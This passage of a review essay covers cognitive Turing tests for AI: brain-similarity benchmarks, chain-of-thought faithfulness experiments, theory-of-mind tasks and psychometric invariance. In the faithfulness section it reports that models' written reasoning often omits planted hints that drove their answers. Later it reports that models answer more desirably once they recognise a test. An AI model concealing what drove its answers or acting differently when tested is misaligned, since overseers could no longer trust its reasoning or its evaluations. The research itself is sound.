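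With only two people, there would be one score between people and two for each model. Even if both of a model's scores ranked below the score between people, that ranking would occur by chance one time in three. The significance test therefore could not fail any model, and the verdict would depend entirely on the second condition. Jones and Bergen's pass mark for the imitation game had a similar weakness.

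A third model might score 0.75 with everyone, which is closer than people are to each other. Feather and colleagues suggest this can happen when a model resembles an average brain, because averaging cancels individual quirks. On a strict reading of their definition, the model would still fail because its scores differ from those between people.

### How close current models come

Feather and colleagues collected results from earlier experiments. In macaque inferior temporal cortex, which helps monkeys recognise objects, models were about 90 percent as similar to the animals as the animals were to each other. Models did nearly as well in mouse visual cortex and came close in a part of the rodent brain that supports navigation. They fell far short in part of the monkey frontal cortex, and clearly short in human hearing and language.

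A model that scores 90 percent of the average does not necessarily pass. In the invented example, its score would be 0.56, near the bottom of the range between people, and whether it passed would depend on how many people took part. No model passes the complete test, because even the best vision models make different mistakes from people.

The most ambitious result so far concerns the much smaller brain of the larval zebrafish, which stops swimming when its efforts don't move it forward. In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated fish to explore without any outside reward. They report that its network captured nearly all the variance in activity across the brains of real larvae.

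*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) required more than a good prediction score. A language model's activity also had to predict brain activity better than several controls, such as the same activity shifted in time so that it no longer lined up with the words. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. However, the six models were small by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and beating the best of several noisy controls is hard. Comparisons between different people's brains, which Jia made in only one dataset, also failed the corresponding check. The result is a good reason to distrust raw prediction scores, but it does not show that language models are less similar to a person's brain than another person's brain is.

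### Objections to comparing activity

A good linear fit may reflect inputs that the model and the brain share, which was also the problem with using brain scans as evidence for Centaur. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) demonstrates this problem with a widely used set of recordings from people reading short passages. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, so sentences from the same passage ended up in both. Brain activity drifts slowly, which makes neighbouring recordings similar whatever the words mean. As a result, features that contained no linguistic information predicted brain activity extremely well when the sentences were shuffled. When the researchers kept neighbouring sentences together, the best predictions came from the GPT-2 XL layers that had performed worst with shuffled sentences.

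Comparing people with each other does not remove this problem, because two people who hear the same story also hear the same rhythm and word frequencies. Evidence about the order of processing is harder to explain this way. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that the order of a model's layers matches the timing of the brain responses they predict best. The match was stronger in larger models and with longer context, and word predictability did not explain it.

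Critics also say that linear prediction is too flexible, since a weighted sum can pick out whatever is useful in a model and ignore the rest. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), whose team shares an author with Feather's, respond in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that the mapping should be the strictest one that still links real brains accurately. Matching single neurons one to one would be too strict, because it fails even between members of the same species. They also predict in both directions, because a prediction from model to brain can leave out model features that the brain lacks, but a prediction from brain to model has to account for them. In human brain scans, predicting the brain from the models barely separated several vision models, while predicting the models from the brain separated them clearly.

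Similarity measures can also disagree. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) points out that linear regression depends on the relative strength of activity patterns in only one of the two systems, while centered kernel alignment (CKA), another common measure, depends on it in both. Feather and colleagues reply that regression and RSA have led to similar conclusions in several brain areas. They say researchers can choose a measure to suit their question, but recommend using many.

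Agreement between measures is less reassuring if they all miss the same difference. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of networks to recognise handwritten digits. In one group, an extra training goal pushed units to specialise in particular digits. Both groups were about 98.5 percent accurate, and their RSA scores were nearly identical (0.958 and 0.961), as were their CKA scores. Yet the specialised networks used more separate pathways for each digit and did slightly worse on very blurred images. A model could therefore pass the NeuroAI test on either measure and still have a different internal organisation.

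The remaining objection is that a mind unlike ours would fail the test. Feather and colleagues accept that artificial systems may surpass the brain, but they use the brain as a reference point because it is the only example of intelligence everyone agrees on. This is a good defence of the test as a standard for brain models. But they also present the test as a benchmark for the science of intelligence more broadly, and there the objection stands, because a system that fails could be unintelligent or intelligent in its own way.

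A pass would show that the model and the brain represent the tested pictures or sentences similarly. It would not establish strong equivalence either, because two systems can hold similar information at one stage and then use it differently.

### Whether written reasoning affects the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before answering. The text is *faithful* if it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. Researchers cannot check this directly, so they change the text and see whether the answer changes.

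The simplest change is to cut it short. *LIFT* (2025) scores the effect of removing step i and everything after it as

log p(answer, given all the steps) − log p(answer, given only the steps before i).

If the model gives its answer a probability of 90 percent with the full text and 30 percent after the cut, the score is ln 0.9 − ln 0.3 = 1.10. A score near zero means that the model gives the answer about the same probability without the cut text.

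Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran this test and three others on a model from Anthropic. In one of them, they inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue. One question said that 30 percent of an invented people own a television, and that 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model clearly used the altered text, calculating 6 percent. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67 percent.

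Writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on easy science questions. The other two tests checked whether the written reasoning helped for some reason other than its meaning. Replacing it with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording it made little difference, so the model was probably not encoding hidden information in its choice of words.

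Written reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion on seven of the eight tasks. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the larger model could often answer without writing out its reasoning. Both models are very old, but if this explanation is right, any model should depend more on its written reasoning as a task gets harder for it.

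In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Renee Jia (not the Jia of the brain study) and Mu (2026) tested this with three small models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

| Model | School mathematics | Knowledge questions | Hard reasoning |
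|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The kind of corruption differed between tasks, so Jia and Mu also ran a fairer comparison. When they changed numbers in Gemma's reasoning, the error carried through in 3.9 percent of school problems and 64.5 percent of hard arithmetic problems. Some of the figures for hard reasoning are probably too high, because the scoring software marked some correct answers wrong. In a random sample that people checked, Gemma's rate was 24 percent instead of 44, still higher than on the easier tasks. The DeepSeek model, trained specially for reasoning, resisted errors much better than the other two on knowledge questions and hard reasoning, but not better than Gemma on school mathematics. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters, so current models may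 have very different rates.

A model's recovery from a single corrupted step is not enough evidence to call the text "decorative", as Jia and Mu do. A person who found a wrong number in their notes for an easy sum might ignore it and carry on correctly, and the lines they wrote next could still matter to the answer. When an error does carry through, it shows that the model used the text but, as Jia and Mu acknowledge, not that the text describes the computation inside the network.

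They also looked at that computation. A small classifier that read Gemma's internal activity could predict fairly well whether an error would carry through. But activity that predicts what a model will do does not necessarily cause it. When they pushed the activity in the directions that such classifiers relied on, the outcome rarely changed, and the most effective setting changed it in 14 of 57 cases.

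### Planted hints and people's own explanations

Testers can learn more about faithfulness if they know one real cause of the answer. They ask the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular option, then look at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. If the hint changed 40 answers, and it appears in the model's reasoning for 8 of them, the reasoning included a known cause 20 percent of the time.

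Lanham and colleagues describe an early test by Turpin and colleagues, in which the examples before a question favoured one answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but its reasoning gave other grounds and never mentioned the examples. Chen and colleagues tested newer reasoning models in 2025, and according to Jia and Mu, those models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time. This is the clearest evidence that written reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer. Even when a model mentions the hint, its reasoning could still omit other influences.

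People can also fail to recognize what influenced their choices. In an experiment described by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position had affected their choice, almost everyone said it had not.

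Those people were explaining a choice they had already made. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people give more useful reports when they say what they are thinking as they work, without trying to justify it. Newell and Simon had collected such reports to compare with GPS. These reports still have gaps, and Richardson and colleagues stress that people cannot put much of their skill into words. An experienced doctor, for example, may see that a patient is seriously ill before they can say why.

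A model's reasoning text is more like written working in an exam than like speech, because the model can read its earlier steps and build on them. A researcher can also return the same model to the same point in the text, change one line and run it again, which nobody can do with a person.

Written reasoning can therefore serve as a think-aloud record when the task is hard enough for the model to need it, when changing a step changes the later steps and the answer to match, and when the text mentions influences that the testers planted. Researchers have to check these conditions for each model and type of task, and they need the full text, which ARC Prize did not have for GPT-6 Astra. Even then, the record contains only the intermediate results the model wrote down. The line "0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072" shows that the model multiplied two numbers but not how the network found the product, just as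 a person who says the line aloud doesn't show how they found it.

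## What an inference from test score to cognition requires

Suppose a language model reads that Sally put her marble in a basket and went out, and that Anne then moved it to a box. When asked where Sally will look for the marble, the model answers "in the basket", which is correct because Sally doesn't know about the move. Psychologists use false-belief tasks like this one to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. It takes several steps to get from the model's answer to the conclusion that it has theory of mind, or even that it thinks about Sally as a person would, and each step needs different evidence.

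| Step | Claim in this example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to score | The model gets about 90 percent of such stories right | A clear scoring rule, enough stories, and similar results on a second run |
| Score to ability | It can work out what people believe | Success on new and altered stories that block easier ways to pass |
| Ability to process | It does this as people do | Human-like errors and changes, and evidence from inside the model |

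More correct answers would make the score more certain, but they could all come from the same shortcut. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, recommend that testers argue explicitly for each step of the inference, as designers of educational exams do, and offer a checklist of 16 questions. Like Moor, they treat a score as inductive evidence rather than a definition. They also recommend choosing a narrow ability in advance, because people who disagree about "understanding" may still agree on whether a system can follow a story about a marble.

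### Having an ability and showing it

Psychologists distinguish competence, the ability itself, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who cheats can pass an exam without the competence, and one who panics can fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers often suspect language models of succeeding without the relevant competence but rarely consider that they might fail despite having it.

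The wording of a test can require a skill other than the one being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank, who asked models which was the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Models often did worse at this than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. A model can evidently give grammatical sentences higher probability without being good at answering questions about grammar.

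A model can also fail because it does too little computation. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few internal processing steps it favoured "jars", but after more steps it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

It is not always clear whether the cause of a failure lies outside the ability being tested. In letter puzzles, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and makes the same change to another. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzle used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code. This explanation is plausible, but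 a defender could explain away almost any failure in a similar way, so it is convincing only if removing the supposed obstacle restores performance.

### The transparent container

In one of Michal Kosinski's tests, Anna finds a container she has never seen. It holds ice cream, but the label says "jam", and she is delighted when she reads it. The model has to say what she loves eating. The answer is jam, since she can't see inside, and GPT-4 got such questions right about 90 percent of the time. Tomer Ullman then made the container transparent. Anna can now see the ice cream, so that must be what she loves, but GPT-3.5 still answered jam. On a larger set of these altered stories, GPT-4 was right only about 20 percent of the time.

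*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT solved a false-belief story but failed an easier one in which the character's belief was true. Failures like this suggested that models had passed the original false-belief tests without having a theory of mind.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) added one detail at a time to the stories about transparent containers to find out why language models failed on them.

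| Detail added | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |

The last row shows that a longer story with another mention of Anna's thoughts was not enough. GPT-4 mainly needed to be told that she recognised the ice cream. Pi and colleagues conclude that the model was failing to make the common-sense inference that someone who looks at something recognises it.

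This reason for failure is only partly separate from theory of mind. Knowing that people usually recognise what they see is arguably part of theory of mind, and telling GPT-4 that Anna recognises the contents comes close to stating her belief. The result shows that GPT-4 could use the belief once it was supplied, which takes more than matching the label, but not that it could work out the belief unaided.

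Newer models do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) used newly written altered stories so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 all got full marks on a story in which a see-through shoebox holds toys but has a shoe label. They also solved most of the other alterations, but almost every model failed two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and leaves, and Lin moves the flower to an aquarium. The expected answer is that Adu will look in the aquarium when he returns, because he can see the flower there. GPT-5 got half marks and the others got none.

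De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because they could not picture the scene. But the story also says that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and it never says he looks around, so "the bag" is a defensible answer. The researchers wrote only one story for each alteration and did not compare the models with people. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) point out in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* that adults also fail some altered stories.

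A high score on false-belief questions can also hide a bias. In benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100 percent of false-belief questions correctly but only 36 percent of true-belief questions. A program that always named the object's old location would get every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong. The older GPT-4o had the opposite tendency, scoring 39 percent on false-belief questions and 81 percent on true-belief questions. Testers should therefore use both kinds of question and report the scores separately.

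### How one model tracks a false belief

Even a model that solved every story might not solve them the way people do. Sahin and colleagues looked inside a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as it worked on three kinds of task. In one, a character's belief went out of date when an object moved, and in another, a photograph went out of date in the same way. The third used computer code in which a copied list keeps its old values after the original changes.

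The researchers studied the model's attention heads, components that gather information from earlier in the text. They copied one head's output from one prompt into another and measured how much this changed the model's answer. A group of heads in the middle layers affected the answer when a belief no longer matched the world, and mostly the same heads did so for photographs and code. Another group, in later layers, retrieved the answer.

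Sahin and colleagues then took the pattern of activity associated with an outdated photograph and added it to the model's activity while it read stories about beliefs. This pushed the answer towards the alternative location at least as strongly as the pattern from the belief stories did. The model seems to rely heavily on a general mechanism for detecting that a record is out of date, whether or not the record is a belief.

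In people, a brain region near where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, although some researchers question how specialised it is. This counts against a close match between the processes people and the model use, but it isn't decisive, because people may also have a general mechanism for outdated records, and Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model has an additional mechanism for beliefs.

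Experiments like this are rare. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, distinguish what a model does, what information its activity contains, and whether the model uses that information. They find plenty of evidence about behaviour but little about use, partly because such experiments require access to the model's network. They find almost none for agents that act and use tools.

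### Equal conditions

A comparison between people and machines can mislead if the people get more help. Lakretz and colleagues tested both on sentences with clauses inside clauses, where a verb has to agree with a noun many words earlier, and people did better. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

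The machine can also have the advantage. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who decides in each round whether to work or shirk. The employer, a program that adapts to the player, decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, but people had four seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds, whereas the models' prompts included the history of choices.

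The same text can be easy for people and hard for models, or the reverse, so giving both identical materials does not always make the test fair. Researchers have to decide which of the test's demands are part of the ability they are testing and try to equalise the rest.

### When a human test measures something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. In the inspection game, for example, a high payoff is supposed to show that a player can anticipate the employer. When Sohail and colleagues told a DeepSeek model to predict the employer's move before each choice, its average payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1 points a round, yet its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 14.2 to 22.4 with predictions that were worse than chance. Good predictions cannot explain these gains. The models may have benefited from switching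 more often between working and shirking, since groups that switched more also tended to earn more.

Sohail and colleagues therefore looked beyond payoffs and fitted several models of decision-making to the choices. The best fit for people's choices was a model in which players consider how their moves will influence the employer.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving a human test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. Designers of human tests choose questions whose answers correlate in a sample of people and check that the scores predict other things about those people. Anyone who gives the test to a machine has to check these relationships again.

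A test's correlation with other AI benchmarks is weak evidence that it measures intelligence, because all the scores might mostly reflect how much computing power went into training. A simple average also depends on which questions the designers happened to include. MMLU, a popular benchmark of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on law could raise its average substantially, but it would be odd to call this an increase in general intelligence.

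### Equal totals, different patterns

Psychologists check for measurement invariance, which means that a test works the same way for different groups. In this invented example, four people and four models take a test meant to measure how outgoing they are, rating two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreeing with "I am quiet" counts against being outgoing, so the testers subtract that rating from 6 before adding the two ratings together.

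| | "I am talkative" | "I am quiet" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Person 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Model 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Model 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The people who call themselves talkative deny being quiet, while the models that agree with one statement agree with both. This difference doesn't show up in the averages, which make the two groups look equally outgoing because both average 3 on each statement and 6 in total. The models differ from one another only in how readily they agree, and their totals don't show that either.

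A simple model of a test describes each item's score as

X = α + λξ + ε,

where ξ is the trait, α is a baseline, ε is noise, and λ is the item's loading, or how strongly the score depends on the trait. Measurement invariance requires that subjects with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to:

F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ).

Here F is the distribution of answers. In people, both items have positive loadings once the testers reverse-score the second. In the models, the two scores move in opposite directions, so one loading would have to be negative. The test therefore fails even the weaker requirement that loadings be equal for people and models.

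Real models show much the same pattern. *GYROval* (2026) summarises a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. People's ratings of oppositely worded statements had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82, while models' ratings had correlations of +0.61 to +0.81. Habits such as agreeing with everything accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation in models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's. Models can also recognise that they are taking a test. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), their answers become more socially desirable as they see more questions.

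Some researchers consider strict invariance too demanding. *GYROval* points out that a well-known measure of human values lacks it across countries. This is a good reason to tolerate small differences, but not a correlation that changes sign. These results come from questionnaires about personality and values, so researchers would have to check tests of memory and reasoning separately. They could start by asking whether models that do badly on one memory task also do badly on others, as people tend to.

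### Which people, and what if they fail?

The same machine can be judged differently depending on which humans it is compared with. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports Kosinski's finding that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children. That score might look poor compared with adults' scores, and a model that matches the children's total may still fail different tasks than they do.

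Adults do not always score highly on cognitive tests. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), people and models had to plan and act to influence what others believed. On the false-belief tasks, people succeeded about 55 percent of the time and GPT-5 about 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded slightly less than half the time, which was not significantly different from people. A tester who expected near-perfect scores would have concluded that many of the people lacked theory of mind. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this mistake of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability, which Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation".

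Testers can avoid this by using the agreement between people as the target, as the NeuroAI Turing Test does. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of their CogGym experiments with 521 new participants, the R² between the new and original human averages was 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Averages don't show how much individuals vary. Suppose a test has 20 process features and counts someone as human-like only if they fall within the middle 95 percent of people on every one. If the features are independent, the chance that a person passes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Nearly two thirds of people would fail, even though each limit excludes only 5 percent of them.

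People have failed the imitation game too. Sugawara and Tsugita mention that judges in the Loebner competition mistook a person for a machine because the person wrote long, polished, informative paragraphs. Those judges were wrong, but a test of typical memory may correctly class someone with an exceptional memory as unusual. Testers should run the test on people whose data they did not use to set the standard, and publish how many fail. If a third of those people fail, a machine's failure is weak evidence that it works differently from people.

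### A model, a persona or an agent

Researchers also need to say what they have tested. A bare language model, the same model with a persona prompt, and an agent that uses the model with memory and tools can get different scores. An agent that runs code to count positions in a scrambled alphabet can solve the puzzle even if the model alone cannot. Van Duijn and colleagues give another example, in which extra steps for reasoning and checking turned failed teamwork in the card game Hanabi into reasonable play.

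The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook someone reliably consults can be part of that person's memory. On that view, an agent's notes could be part of its memory too, although Richardson and colleagues do not count them. It can be reasonable either to count the notes or to assess only the bare model, as long as the tester applies the same rule to people. An agent with notes should therefore be compared with a person who has a notebook, rather than a person without one.

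The number of subjects can also be unclear. Sohail and colleagues tested 2,099 "agents", but these were repeated runs of a few models. Repeated runs give a more precise estimate of how those models behave with those prompts, but they do not add other kinds of model to the sample. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) criticises researchers for drawing conclusions about language models in general from a few closed systems, and examines 41 open ones instead. Even a larger sample may contain many closely related models, since developers often build several from the same original network. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed whether to treat a model as one individual or as a population, which makes it hard to say what a representative sample would be.

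### Whether people are the right standard

People are the only beings that everyone agrees can think and use language. We also learned what words like "memory" and "belief" mean mainly from human cases, and language models learn from human writing. So it seems sensible to look for cognition in machines by checking whether they resemble people. Without that comparison, a tester might call any useful score "memory" and have no good way to show that the name fits. Sühr and colleagues want tests designed for AI, but even they say that a claim to measure a trait with a clear human counterpart needs strong links to indicators of the human trait.

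Millière and Rathkopf accept human cognition as a starting point, but they reject the assumption that a machine lacks real competence if it succeeds by a method people don't use. They call this assumption "mechanistic chauvinism". Suppose a network learns a general procedure for addition that differs from ours. Unlike a lookup table, it can add numbers that weren't in its training data, and Millière and Rathkopf see no reason to deny that it can add. Similarly, Qwen2.5 might not handle false beliefs the way people do, but its method also works for photographs and code, so it is more general than a set of memorised stories.

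One proposal is to let researchers revise their idea of an ability as they learn how machines work. But a sympathetic researcher could then redefine the ability whenever a machine fails. A revision is more convincing if it leads to new predictions about where the machine will succeed and fail.

Universal psychometrics tries to avoid a human standard. José Hernández-Orallo, David Dowe and a colleague set it out in 2014 as a way to measure the abilities of people, animals and machines on common scales. One approach is to define a task's difficulty mathematically. A very short program can continue the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, while a more complicated pattern needs a longer program. Testers can rank patterns without human scores, using the length of the shortest program that produces each one, and then find the hardest patterns that a subject can still predict.

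The best argument for this approach is that a mind very unlike ours could still do well. The approach also avoids treating perfect recall as a fault. But program length depends partly on the programming language, and no general method can find the shortest program for every pattern. Testers must also choose how to present the patterns, and their choice may suit some subjects better than others. More importantly for cognitive Turing tests, the result still measures success, like a benchmark score.

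A universal scale is therefore better suited to measuring how capable a machine is than to testing whether it works as people do. The second question requires human data because it compares the machine with people. But a machine that fails a cognitive Turing test may still have the ability in question and use it differently, so researchers need separate evidence that it cannot do the task before concluding that it lacks the ability.
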